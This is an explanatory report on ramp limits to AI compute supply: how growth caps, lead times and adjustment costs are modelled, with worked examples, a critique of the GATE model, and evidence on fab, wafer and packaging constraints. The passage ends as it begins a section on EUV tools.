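# Ramp limits on the supply of AI compute: how fast industry can respond to demand, and what this does to scenarios

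## What is a ramp limit?

A ramp limit is a bound on how much productive capacity can grow in a given period, however much buyers will pay. It can be a percentage (at most 30% a year) or an absolute amount (at most 15 new units a year). Ramp limits matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI companies depend on compute, which means the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the buildings and electricity that keep those chips working. Demand for compute has outrun supply. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview that the research institute updated in November 2026, reports that leaders at most major AI companies have publicly said they want more chips than they can buy. High prices give suppliers a strong reason to expand, and they are expanding, but chip factories and power stations take time to build.

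Energy modellers faced this problem before the AI boom. They simulate how a country might replace coal plants with wind farms over several decades, and without a limit on building speed, a program that only minimises cost will build ten thousand turbines in a single year. *Quantifying seasonal hydrogen storage demands under cost and market uptake uncertainties* (2024) adds a yearly growth limit to a model of gas infrastructure to rule out "unrealistic overnight build-outs". *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) calls much the same thing an "implementation speed constraint", which caps how much capacity can be added per unit of time.

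### Ceilings, lead times and adjustment costs

Suppose a bakery sells out by nine every morning and its owner wants to expand. Newcomers can learn the trade only beside experienced bakers, and it takes two experienced bakers a year to train one newcomer. The staff can then grow by at most 50% a year, however long the queue outside. This is a ramp limit in percentage form. If the region's only oven-builder made two ovens a year and that were the constraint instead, the limit would be absolute, and the bakery's maximum percentage growth would fall as it got bigger. Two more ovens would double the capacity of a bakery that has two but add only a tenth to one that has twenty. Several other obstacles to growth look like ramp limits but behave differently.

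A ceiling limits the level that capacity can ever reach. The bakery has floor space for thirty ovens, but the owner may take three years or fifteen to install them all. Energy models set ceilings and ramp limits separately. *Minimum-regret hydrogen supply chain strategies to foster the energy transition* (2024) sets one maximum for a technology's total capacity and another for how much can be added in a single year. *Bidirectional coupling of a long-term integrated assessment model REMIND v3.0.0* (2022), which describes a model of the energy system and the economy, caps capacity at a region's natural potential and separately caps how much wind and solar power the region can add in the near term.

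A lead time is the delay between the decision to expand and the first useful output. An oven ordered in January, for example, might arrive in September. This delay alone doesn't limit how much capacity the owner can add, since they could order ten ovens instead of one and receive them all in September. It becomes a ramp limit when each round of expansion has to wait for the one before. *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) analyzes this case for an industry that grows as fast as it can. When construction is quick, the growth rate depends on how fast the industry reinvests in new production capacity. When construction is very slow, a firm must wait for its current projects to finish and earn money before it can start more, so the construction time sets the growth rate.

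An adjustment cost is the extra cost per unit of expanding faster, as when the oven-builder agrees to work nights for double pay. It makes speed expensive but not impossible. MESSAGE, a long-lived energy model, once had only hard limits on growth. IAMC's *Technological change in energy*, a page by a consortium of climate and energy modellers, notes that under such limits even a technology far better than its rivals could not spread any faster. MESSAGE's modellers responded with "soft" limits, which, as MESSAGE documentation's *Technological change* explains, permit faster growth at additional cost. It is often hard to tell from outside whether a bottleneck in AI compute is a true ramp limit or only a steep adjustment cost. The distinction matters because the buyers have very large sums to spend, which could overcome an adjustment cost but not a true ramp limit.

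Power engineers use a similar term, ramp rate, for how fast an existing generator changes its output, whereas a ramp limit concerns how fast new capacity can be built. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, defines ramp rate in megawatts per minute, according to PS-Wiki's *Ramp*. Texas RE says grid operators in Texas analyse each generator's ramp rate to see whether the fleet can follow swings in sun, wind and consumption. *Open Source Energy System Modeling Using Break-Even Costs to Inform State-Level Policy* (2020) puts the ramp rate of natural gas units at more than 100% within an hour, but building another gas plant takes much longer.

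### From lithography tools to power

The supply chain for AI compute starts with ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print features smaller than a virus onto silicon wafers. Chipmakers use these machines in factories called fabs. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge AI processors, mostly in Taiwan, including those that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design.

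An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and are the most expensive part of an AI chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's HBM. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one AI accelerator. TSMC calls its packaging process CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI estimates that fabs make the processor dies roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging takes place roughly 8 weeks before it ships.

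Manufacturers mount the accelerators in servers, along with networking and cooling equipment, and the servers go into data centres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI assumes in its timelines that the last stage, fitting out, takes 150 days from a finished roof to the first running servers, or longer if the cooling or power supply is late. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cost of a single site, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, at $32 billion and its electricity needs at about those of Seattle's population. The last link in the chain is power, without which the chips stay in warehouses. Supplying it requires both power plants and interconnection, which is the approval and physical work needed to connect a power plant or a large user to the grid.

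Epoch AI writes that output "scales only as fast as the slowest link". The slowest link at a given time is the binding constraint, and relaxing any other constraint does not speed up output. Capital expenditure (capex, the money that firms put into long-lived assets such as fabs, power plants and data centres) therefore adds compute only if it reaches that link. A teaching calculator from Stanford University sets the growth of supply equal to the minimum of the growth rates of chips, memory, energy and network. Raising chip production far enough in the calculator moves the bottleneck to energy.

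A single line is a little too simple, because AI does not use the same share of every input. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor dies. They could double their use of dies three times without any new fabs, provided that they outbid the makers of phones and laptops. But they could increase their use of packaging by only about a tenth before they needed new packaging lines. An industry can grow much faster than its suppliers while it buys a small share of their output, but not once it buys nearly all of it.

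### Units of compute

Writers measure compute in several units, and a growth rate in one does not carry over to another. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, counts in equivalents of the H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. To convert another chip, Epoch AI divides its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These peak figures come from specification sheets, and performance on real work can differ. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year in which compute grew 2.6-fold.

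The other common unit is the gigawatt (GW) of AI capacity, which measures compute by the electric power it draws. Figures in GW differ in what they include. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* says that the chips in its database would draw over 10 GW, while Epoch AI also says that powering all the chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW. The two figures cover much the same chips, but the larger one multiplies their rated power by 2.5 to include servers, networking, cooling and the rest of the facility. Some figures fall in between because they count the computing equipment but not the building, which adds another 20–50%, according to Epoch AI. All of these figures describe capacity, and average consumption is about 60–80% of it.

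Counts of chips and running data centres can also differ for a while, because Epoch AI records chips when suppliers deliver them, and installing them takes more time.

### Stock and flow

The stock is the compute installed at a given moment, and the flow is the new compute that industry adds each year. People often misunderstand growth rates because they confuse the two. Suppose installed compute starts at 20 GW, industry adds 10 GW in the first year, annual additions then grow 25% a year, and all chips stay in use.

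| Year | New compute (GW) | Stock at year's end (GW) | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 50% |
| 2 | 12.5 | 42.5 | 42% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 58.1 | 37% |

Output rises every year, but the stock's growth rate falls from 50% to 37% because the first year's 10 GW was large relative to the 20 GW already in place. If the pattern continues, it will fall towards 25%, the rate at which output grows. Someone who saw only the first year's stock figures might conclude that the industry can expand by 50% a year, twice the true rate. A forecaster who states a ramp limit therefore has to say whether it applies to the stock or the flow. For example, Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions of computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is a measure of the flow.

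That rate is in computing power and the table is in gigawatts, so comparing them requires a conversion. Epoch AI estimates that leading chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year. If new shipments improve at that pace, 25% annual growth in the gigawatts shipped means about 75% annual growth in the computing power shipped (1.25 × 1.4 = 1.75).

Ignoring chip retirement causes less error than one might expect. Epoch AI also ignores it in its totals, reasoning that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever. The error would be larger if growth slowed, since old chips would then be a larger share of the stock.

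### Why forecasters care

If demand in the example reaches 60 GW by the end of the second year, a model without a ramp limit sets capacity at 60 GW too. Such a model cannot produce a shortage, in which demand at current prices exceeds what installed capacity can serve. With output growing at 25% a year, capacity reaches only 42.5 GW and buyers go without 17.5 GW. Doubling output in the second year would bring capacity to 50 GW (20 GW at the start, 10 GW added in the first year and 20 GW in the second), so output would have to triple to close the gap. If the same expansion had begun a year sooner, capacity would have reached 58.1 GW, nearly enough to meet demand. An averted shortage is a scenario in which capacity stays at or above demand because expansion began early enough, ran fast enough, or demand eased.

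Much of the result then depends on the number chosen for the limit, so a ramp limit is only about as reliable as the evidence for that number. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017) lists assumed diffusion rates among the most critical assumptions in long-term energy studies, and cites evidence that modellers may have set these rates too low compared with how technologies have spread in the past. A limit can also be too loose. *Quantifying seasonal hydrogen storage demands under cost and market uptake uncertainties* points out that a limit of 25% a year, compounded over its seven planning periods, would let capacity grow more than 2,000-fold, so it would not restrict growth. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* warns that a modeller who adds such a limit may only be replacing one outside assumption with another.

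Ramp limits can affect the pace of AI progress as well as the price of chips. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow because of bottlenecks in data or energy, and also plausible that it will continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. A forecaster's view of which will happen depends partly on two empirical questions: how fast each link in the supply chain can grow, and what follows if supply keeps up with demand.

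## How is a ramp limit written into a scenario model?

A scenario model usually works one year at a time, comparing the industry's current capacity with demand to calculate the next year's capacity. A ramp limit is an extra formula in that calculation. Modellers can choose from several formulas, and two that look equally reasonable can produce quite different shortages.

### One jump in demand, four limits

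Suppose an industry's capacity is 1 and exactly meets demand. Demand then triples overnight and stays at 3. Let K(t) be the capacity in year t.

A percentage cap has the form

K(t+1) ≤ (1 + g) × K(t)

where g is the fastest growth rate the modeller allows. At 40% a year, capacity passes 3 early in the fourth year. The exact time is ln 3 / ln 1.4, or about 3.3 years. The size of the industry doesn't appear in this calculation, so tripling from 1 megawatt takes as long as tripling from 100 GW.

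An absolute cap limits the amount added:

K(t+1) ≤ K(t) + A

If A is half the initial capacity, the industry needs four years to add the missing 2 units.

With a lead time of L years, capacity depends on past orders:

K(t) = K(t−1) + N(t−L)

Here N is the capacity firms ordered L years earlier. If the lead time is two years and nothing limits the size of an order, firms order 2 units on the first day and catch up two years later.

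A ceiling, K(t) ≤ M, has no effect on speed. If M is 2, capacity can double at once, but it never reaches 3.

| Limit | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Demand met after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% a year | 1.40 | 1.96 | 2.74 | 3.00 | 3.3 years |
| 0.5 units a year | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 4 years |
| Two-year lead time | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2 years |
| Ceiling at 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | never |

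Buyers care how much compute they go without as well as when the shortage ends. The three shortages end at very different dates, with the lead time the mildest limit judging by the last column, but the total shortfall is almost the same under all three. Under the lead time, buyers are 2 units short for two years, or 4 unit-years. Under the absolute cap, the gap shrinks steadily from 2 units to zero over four years, which is also 4 unit-years. Under the percentage cap, the total is about 3.9 unit-years.

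Real industries can face more than one limit at once. If firms need two years to open their first new factories and can then grow by at most 40% a year, they catch up after 5.3 years. If the 40% cap applies to the flow of new capacity instead of the total stock, and the industry adds 0.2 units in the first year, catching up takes about 4.8 years.

### Limits that bend

Caps are abrupt: growth of 40% is free and growth of 41% is impossible. An S-curve is smoother. In its standard form, the logistic curve, growth is almost exponential at first and slows as capacity approaches a saturation level M:

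dK/dt = k × K × (1 − K/M)

While K is tiny compared with M, the bracket is close to 1 and capacity grows at its full rate. When K reaches half of M, the growth rate has halved. Setting k to 0.34 gives early growth of 40% a year, the same as the percentage cap above. If the modeller also sets M to 3, the new level of demand, capacity takes 8.6 years to reach 90% of that level and never quite meets it. If M is 10 instead, capacity passes 3 after four years. A guess about the eventual size of the market therefore strongly affects how fast the modelled industry grows now, which is a problem because nobody can observe the eventual size of a young market.

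A convex adjustment cost works through the price. "Convex" means that each additional unit in a given year costs more than the one before. A simple version is

cost = N + N²/K

where N is the capacity added this year and the ordinary price of a unit is 1. Adding all 2 missing units in the first year costs 6, three times the ordinary price. Adding half a unit a year for four years costs about 2.6 in total, because each addition is small compared with the capacity already there. The formula doesn't give a catch-up time. Buyers choose one by weighing the extra 3.4 against what they would lose by waiting, so a richer or more impatient buyer faces a shorter shortage.

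### The scarcest input

All of these formulas describe a single kind of capacity, but AI compute needs several inputs at once. The usual way to combine them is to take a minimum:

usable chips = min(chips, memory / m, power / p)

where m is the memory and p the power that each chip needs. A modeller can give each input its own ramp limit, compute each one's capacity for the year and let the smallest set the result. The requirements change too. If new chips do more computation per watt, the same power supply supports more compute, even when nobody has built a power station.

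The model has to take the minimum over the levels of the inputs. Stanford's teaching calculator takes the minimum over their growth rates instead, which is simpler but ignores slack, the spare capacity in an input. Suppose the industry has power for twice as many chips as it owns, and chips grow by 45% a year and power by 15%, the calculator's default values. The calculator gives growth of 15% from the first day. But the industry could grow at 45% for three years, until the chips had used up the spare power, and would then slow to 15%. A forecaster who knows every growth rate but not the slack can misidentify the binding constraint for years.

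In other models, shortages limit growth more gradually. *Feeding the Machine*, by Özgün, McConnell and colleagues, describes a simulation built at the Norwegian firm DNV that covers data centres from 1980 to 2060. The simulation calculates how many new data centres the industry would want, given demand and revenue, then multiplies that number by the fraction that chip production and the power grid can support. The paper treats the grid as the more serious obstacle because its expansion depends on regulation and local infrastructure as well as on the market.

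### Where the formulas come from

In economics, the lead-time form goes back to Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (1982), a paper about booms and recessions. They assumed that new capital takes four quarters to build, with a quarter of its cost spent in each. Firms therefore start spending on a project about a year before it produces anything, and this year's output depends on what they started last year. Economists at the time more often used adjustment costs to model the difficulty of expanding, but Kydland and Prescott argued for the construction delay instead.

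Energy modellers adopted growth caps for the more practical reason of stopping their models from building new capacity overnight. Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2012) note in *Future capacity growth of energy technologies* that modellers document and justify these caps much less well than costs or efficiencies.

Wilson and colleagues tested whether scenarios built this way resemble the growth of real industries. They fitted logistic curves to the cumulative capacity of eight technologies, including oil refineries, nuclear power, jet aircraft, cars and compact fluorescent bulbs, in the regions where each first spread. From each curve they took two numbers. The extent is the level at which growth flattened out, adjusted for the size of the energy system at the time. The duration, Δt, is the number of years the technology took to go from 10% to 90% of that level, and it follows directly from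 the steepness of the curve:

Δt = ln 81 / k

A technology with early growth of 40% a year has a duration of about 13 years.

Larger expansions took longer. A single exponential line explained 84% of the variation across technologies as different as refineries and light bulbs. Each additional 15 years of duration went with roughly ten times the extent.

They then did the same for six kinds of low-carbon power plant in eight scenarios from MESSAGE, the energy model that limits growth with percentage caps. Growth was slower in the scenarios than in history. For nuclear power worldwide, the historical duration was 19 years, compared with more than 85 in every scenario. On a logistic curve, those durations correspond to early growth of about 26% and 5% a year. To match the historical pattern, nuclear power in the scenarios would have had to expand in half the time or reach an extent about a thousand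 times larger.

MESSAGE's caps, which Wilson and colleagues list as a possible cause, are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The same study found broadly the same pattern in REMIND, which uses adjustment costs instead of caps, although REMIND's solar power did match the historical trend. The historical evidence is also thin, with only eight data points, and the gap narrows when the comparison includes only power plants. The method also leaves out technologies that are still growing exponentially, because their curves have no plateau to fit. This removed solar power from the historical sample and would exclude AI compute today.

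### Ordinary and emergency growth

A decade later, *Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply* (Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues, 2022) replaced the single growth limit with a range of possible rates. The paper studied electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Like AI data centres, electrolysers depend on an industry that has to expand very quickly from a small base. The world had about 0.6 GW of them in 2021 and would need 6,000 to 8,000 times as much by 2050 in scenarios that meet the Paris Agreement's climate goals.

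Their formula is a logistic curve in yearly steps:

K(t+1) = K(t) + b × K(t) × (1 − K(t)/M(t))

The saturation level M(t) rises over time because the market for green hydrogen also has to be built. For the European Union, M(t) follows policy targets of 6 GW in 2024, 100 GW in 2030 and 500 GW in 2050, and investors respond to these targets five years ahead. Odenweller and colleagues did not estimate M from past data because such estimates depend heavily on the last few data points, so a temporary slowdown after a recession or a change in subsidies can look like the end of growth.

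Odenweller and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times, drawing the starting capacity and the growth rate b at random from distributions. For ordinary growth, they used wind and solar power between 1995 and 2010, the years when these grew fastest. Growth averaged 39% a year worldwide and 50% in the EU. For emergency growth, they used eleven cases of unusually fast expansion, including American aircraft and cargo ships in the Second World War, French nuclear power, Chinese high-speed rail and smartphones. These averaged 126% a year. Only American wartime production and Covid-19 vaccinations exceeded 100%, and they excluded the vaccinations because these grew so much faster than everything else.

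The EU had a 0.2% chance of reaching its target of 100 GW by 2030 under ordinary growth, and a 49% chance under emergency growth. Reaching 100 GW in seven years from the average starting point of 0.92 GW in 2023 takes growth of about 95% a year. Carbon Brief's *Can green hydrogen grow fast enough for 1.5C* points out that no energy technology has ever doubled its capacity every year.

The average of the model's simulations can mislead because S-curves stay near the bottom and the top for many years but pass quickly through the middle. In the ordinary case, simulated capacities around 2038 therefore fall into two groups, one where hydrogen is still scarce and one where it has nearly caught up with the market. The average lies between them, at a level few simulations produce.

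The two sets of runs use the same formula, starting capacities and targets, and differ only in which past expansions count as precedents. The target looks hopeless if hydrogen resembles wind power, and about as likely as not to be met if it resembles wartime shipbuilding. Both sets of precedents include only successes, since nobody fits growth curves to technologies that never took off, and the model assumes continuous policy support. *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (Odenweller and Ueckerdt) followed 190 projects over three years and found that developers had finished only 7% of the capacity announced for 2023 on schedule.

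### GATE: a price on speed

Not every model of AI includes a ramp limit. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) adds AI computing to a long-term model of energy and the economy. Electricity use is the amount of computation, which depends on income and prices, times the energy per computation. In the baseline, American AI data centres use about 420 terawatt-hours in 2030 and 830 in 2050. Supply and demand balance in every period, so a shortage of compute cannot occur in the model.

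*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the world economy, limits the growth of compute. In the model, a planner divides the world's output between consumption and several kinds of investment, including AI hardware and research. More compute lets AI do more of the work that people do now, which raises output and pays for still more compute. GATE slows this loop with a convex adjustment cost.

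In lightly simplified notation, the function is

S = Q / (χ a H) × [(1 + a I H / Q)^χ − 1]

where Q is the existing stock of compute, H is how much compute a dollar buys at ordinary prices, I is what the new hardware would cost at those prices, and S is what the planner actually has to spend. The timescale a, in years, determines how soon speed becomes expensive, and the exponent χ determines how steeply the expense then rises. When I is small, S is almost equal to I and there is no penalty.

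GATE's default values are 2 years for a and 4 for χ. Putting them into the function gives these costs for one year's expansion:

| New compute, as a share of the stock | Average cost, as a multiple of the ordinary price | Cost of the last unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 40% | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| 100% | 10 | 27 |
| 200% | 39 | 125 |

In the tripling example, the planner could close the gap within a year by paying 39 times the ordinary price. At such speeds, spending sixteen times as much buys only slightly more than twice the compute.

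The two-year timescale comes from how long it takes to build a fab. *GATE* cites a 2021 study by VerWey of 635 fab projects between 1990 and 2020, which found that fabs took between 1.6 and 2.2 years to go from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. Epoch AI rounds this to two years and allows a range of one to four. It treats the inverse, 50% a year, as the growth rate at which adjustment costs become significant, although by its formula the average cost at that rate is already 3.75 times the ordinary price.

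The evidence for the exponent is weaker. Epoch AI uses 2 for ordinary capital such as factories and offices, and assumes a range of 3 to 5 for compute because the supply chain for chips is harder to expand. A higher exponent for compute is sensible, but construction times can't be used to estimate how much more it costs to build a fab quickly. The result is also very sensitive to the choice. Doubling the stock in a year costs 2.3 times the ordinary price at the mild end of both ranges and 156 times at the severe end. The documentation also contains an error here. In its example, a planner spends as much in a year as the whole stock is worth, with an exponent of 2 and a timescale of one year, and loses about 70% to adjustment costs. The formula gives a loss of 27%, so the table seems to have swapped the share lost with the share that survives.

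The default values also fit recent growth badly. Compute grew 2.6-fold in a year by Epoch AI's own measurements, and under the formula, the average cost of that growth would be about 24 times the ordinary price. Buyers are unlikely to have paid that much. One likely reason for the mismatch is that AI companies have expanded partly by taking a larger share of what existing fabs make, and a function calibrated on new fabs would exaggerate the cost of that kind of growth.

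GATE has two further limits on compute. Hardware wears out at 30% a year, an estimate that Epoch AI derives from failures among the 18,688 graphics processors in Titan, an American supercomputer. The planner has to replace this hardware before the stock can grow, and pays the adjustment cost on the replacements too. There is also a soft ceiling:

usable compute = Q / (1 + Q/C)

When the stock equals C, only half of it is usable, and the usable amount never exceeds C, however much hardware is added. Epoch AI derives C from the heat that computers give off, assuming that computing could use at most 1% of the energy the Earth radiates in a year. The default C of 2 × 10^38 operations a year is too high to affect a shortage this decade. It is about twenty billion times GATE's estimate of the compute available for running AI at the start of 2025.

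### Why GATE spends $25 trillion

Even with these steep costs, GATE's planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025. *AI and explosive growth redux*, by Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both worked on the model, puts this at 24% of world output. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and a planner who expects AI to take over much of their work will invest heavily to automate it sooner. The figure falls to about 15% of world output after adding both uncertainty about how far automation can go and the risk that developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, but this is still far more than the world actually invests. Potlogea and Ho take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but say they can't identify the main reason for the gap.

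Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* calls the $25 trillion prediction dubious, mainly because no investor would risk so much on such uncertain returns. A footnote adds that GATE doesn't very explicitly model serial time bottlenecks, meaning delays that have to follow one another.

That footnote identifies a weakness in how GATE limits growth. GATE treats VerWey's two-year wait as a cost, so a planner with enough money can skip it, and $25 trillion is enough. With a fixed two-year lead time, no compute would arrive before 2027 whatever the planner spent. If investors also insisted on seeing results before each new round, the delays would add up. An industry that ordered enough to double its capacity, waited two years for it to arrive, and only then ordered the rest would need four years to triple. With such delays in GATE, the planner would probably spend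 less in the first year, since it is paying partly for speed. How much less is hard to say, because the $50 trillion prize would still be available after the wait.

### How a ramp limit can mislead

Modellers can also go wrong in the opposite direction, by adding limits until the answer looks reasonable. Potlogea and Ho worry that the more bottlenecks they add to moderate their own model's predictions, the more they may be forcing it to give the answer they wanted. A cap is especially open to this problem because it can determine the outcome on its own. In the tripling example, the shortage lasts 4.9 years with a cap of 25%, 3.3 years with 40% and 2.3 years with 60%. Running the model across the whole plausible range at least shows this dependence. Removing the cap also helps, because if nothing changes, the cap was never binding and the result depends on something else.

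Foresight in a model can hide the effect of a ramp limit that does bind. Many energy models are given all future demand from the start, and Wilson and colleagues note that under growth caps such models schedule early investment in technologies needed later. In the tripling example, a planner who sees the jump coming 3.3 years ahead starts growing supply at 40% a year immediately and has 3 units ready when it arrives. The model then shows no shortage, but only because it assumes a forecast that no real chipmaker could have had.

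Percentage caps have a further problem at both ends of the scale. At 40% a year, an industry with 10 megawatts has only 289 megawatts after ten years, even if a single new factory could make more than that in a year. An industry with 100 GW reaches almost 2,900 GW in the same time and adds more than 800 GW of it in the final year. The same percentage is far too strict for the small industry and probably much too loose for the large one. A common remedy is to combine the two kinds of cap:

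yearly additions ≤ min(s + g × K, A)

where s is a start-up allowance that lets a small industry get going, and A is the most that suppliers can deliver in any year. But the new numbers need evidence as well. With an allowance of 50 megawatts a year, the small industry reaches 3,780 megawatts after ten years instead of 289, so a minor-looking constant changes the result thirteenfold. For the large industry, A soon matters more than the growth rate. If suppliers can deliver at most 50 GW a year, it ends the decade at about 590 GW, and raising g from 40% to 60% adds only another 10 GW.

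## How fast can production of AI chips grow?

Since 2022, production of AI chips has grown much faster than the capacity of the factories that make them. Chipmakers produced roughly 20% more advanced wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) each year, and a rapidly rising share of those wafers went to AI instead of phones and laptops. For the newest chips, that share is now close to its maximum. From about 2027, growth will depend mostly on how fast the supply chain itself can expand, which varies widely by stage. Packaging capacity has roughly doubled each year, but a new chip factory takes three to five years to build.

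### Adding machines and building fabs

To produce more wafers, a chipmaker can add machines to a cleanroom it already owns or build a new factory, called a fab. The cleanroom, the hall where the machines stand, has to be almost free of dust. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from March 2026, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, says a fab replaces all of its air every three seconds. He says building a fab takes two to three years, compared with less than a year for a data centre.

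Once the building is ready, the chipmaker still has to get the machines installed, qualify them and raise the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. ASML assembles and tests each EUV tool in the Netherlands, then takes it apart, flies it to the customer in several planes and puts it back together, which Patel says takes many months. To qualify the new machines, engineers run test wafers until the results match those from the old ones. A wafer goes through thousands of steps, and a small deviation in one of them can ruin it. Yield starts low on a new production line, and engineers raise it by tracing defects to their causes. Raising it from 50% to 80% gives 60% more working chips from the same number of wafers.

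TBPN Digest's *Chips or energy what actually bottlenecks the AI buildout in 2026* (2026), which summarises a technology talk show, says a working fab needs another 12 to 18 months to reach a high yield. It doesn't explain where this figure comes from, so the figure is only a rough guide. Adding it to Patel's construction time gives three to four and a half years, close to the three to five years in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. VerWey's average of about two years, which Epoch AI used in GATE, is shorter because it covers only the time until production starts.

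A chipmaker can expand without new construction by adding machines to a finished cleanroom. If the same process already runs there, engineers have also done most of the work on yield, so the main wait is for the machines. An industry with empty cleanroom space can therefore expand much faster than one without it.

TSMC lacks enough cleanroom space to meet demand for its 3 nm process, which most new AI chips use. It began selling 3 nm chips in 2023, mostly for phones and computers. The first version had a poor yield and cost too much, so many customers waited for a second version that needed fewer EUV steps. In 2026, Nvidia, Google and Amazon all moved their main AI chips to 3 nm. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis from Patel's firm, report that TSMC did not have room for enough new machines and would be unable to meet demand fully for two years. In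 the meantime, they expected TSMC to run its 3 nm lines above their nominal capacity and move some production steps to other fabs.

The next process, 2 nm, is also expanding. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in July that 2 nm production was rising rapidly and that chipmakers were also adding capacity at 3, 4 and 5 nm (transcript in StatementDog, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). AI benefits indirectly at first, because Apple is moving its phone chips to 2 nm, which frees 3 nm wafers. But Chen reported in September that both processes were still in short supply (*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, 2026).

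TSMC has responded by spending much more. *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*, a Reuters analysis published by KSL in October, puts TSMC's capital spending for 2026 at $60–64 billion. Patel's interviewer gave a figure of around $40 billion for 2025. A new site takes years to build, so much of the extra money probably won't produce any chips before 2028.

TSMC publishes its revenue from each process but not its wafer output, so outsiders have to estimate growth. Epoch AI divides the revenue by the likely price of a wafer, scales up for TSMC's competitors, and estimates that the chips shipped in 2025 used 3.2–3.5 million wafers at 3 to 5 nm. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) put the 2022 output of 5 nm wafers, then the most advanced in volume production, at about 2 million. These estimates imply growth of 17–21% a year. That is fast for this industry.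 ASML expected wafer capacity of all kinds to grow by 6.5% a year to 2030, in an older forecast described in SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030*.

The ramp limit may be higher than this growth rate of about 20%, though, because many chipmakers doubted at the time that the demand would last. The fabs they started in 2025 and 2026 will provide a better test when they open.

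### Taking wafers from phones and laptops

Production of AI chips could grow faster than fab capacity because AI chips started with a small share of the wafers. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* estimated that Nvidia used perhaps 0.5% of leading-edge wafers in 2022. In theory, its production could have risen about a hundredfold if chipmakers had given it the wafers used for iPhones and laptops. Epoch AI estimates that AI's share had reached about 12% by 2025.

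The two sources of growth multiply:

growth in AI wafers = growth in AI's share × growth in all wafers

On these figures, AI's share grew 24-fold between 2022 and 2025, while the total grew about 1.7-fold. This exaggerates the growth in AI's share, because the 2022 figure covers only Nvidia, whose main AI chip was still made on older 7 nm lines. But even if the share grew only sixfold, it contributed far more to the growth in AI chip production than new fabs did.

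This kind of growth is quick because a fab can switch from one customer's design to another's without new buildings or machines, but it stops quite suddenly. Suppose the output of advanced wafers starts at 100 and grows by 20% a year, while AI's use starts at 12 and doubles every year.

| Year | All advanced wafers | Wafers for AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| 1 | 120 | 24 | 20% |
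| 2 | 144 | 48 | 33% |
| 3 | 173 | 96 | 56% |
| 4 | 207 | 192 | 93% |
| 5 | 249 | at most 249 | 100% |

AI chip production grows by 100% a year for four years, by at most 30% in the fifth and by 20% a year after that. The fabs grow at the same rate throughout, so the slowdown doesn't come from a problem there. Someone who saw only the first four years of AI chip production would have no warning of it.

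In practice it comes sooner than the 12% suggests, because that figure covers the 3, 4 and 5 nm processes together, and engineers can't simply move a chip designed for one process to another. The newest AI chips need 3 nm wafers, and Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60% of these in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. The larger share gives AI about 1.4 times as many 3 nm wafers, before counting any capacity TSMC adds. After 2027, taking all the remaining 3 nm wafers would add only another 16%.

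The capacity still available from phones is also small compared with demand. Chiam and colleagues expect smartphones to use 437,000 wafers at 3 nm in 2026. If TSMC gave a quarter of them to AI, it could make about 0.7 million more of Nvidia's new Rubin chips or 1.5 million more of Google's TPUv7. By Patel's estimate, a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs 55,000 such wafers, so a quarter of the phone wafers would supply about 2 GW and all of them about 8 GW. Patel expects American data centres alone to add roughly 20 GW in 2026. He says no more capacity can be taken from phones and PCs. That claim is slightly stronger than his own firm's figures for 2027 support, but those figures leave room for only one more year of this kind of growth.

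A single AI company can also get more compute by taking chips from its rivals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that one company owns between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any given time. A company that went from 10% to 40% would quadruple its compute even if the world's total did not grow. The largest AI models could therefore keep growing for a while after chip production slowed.

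### EUV tools

New cleanrooms also need EUV tools, which Patel expects to become the binding constraint on AI compute by 2028 or 2029. His estimate of how much compute these tools allow is one of the few that include the arithmetic.

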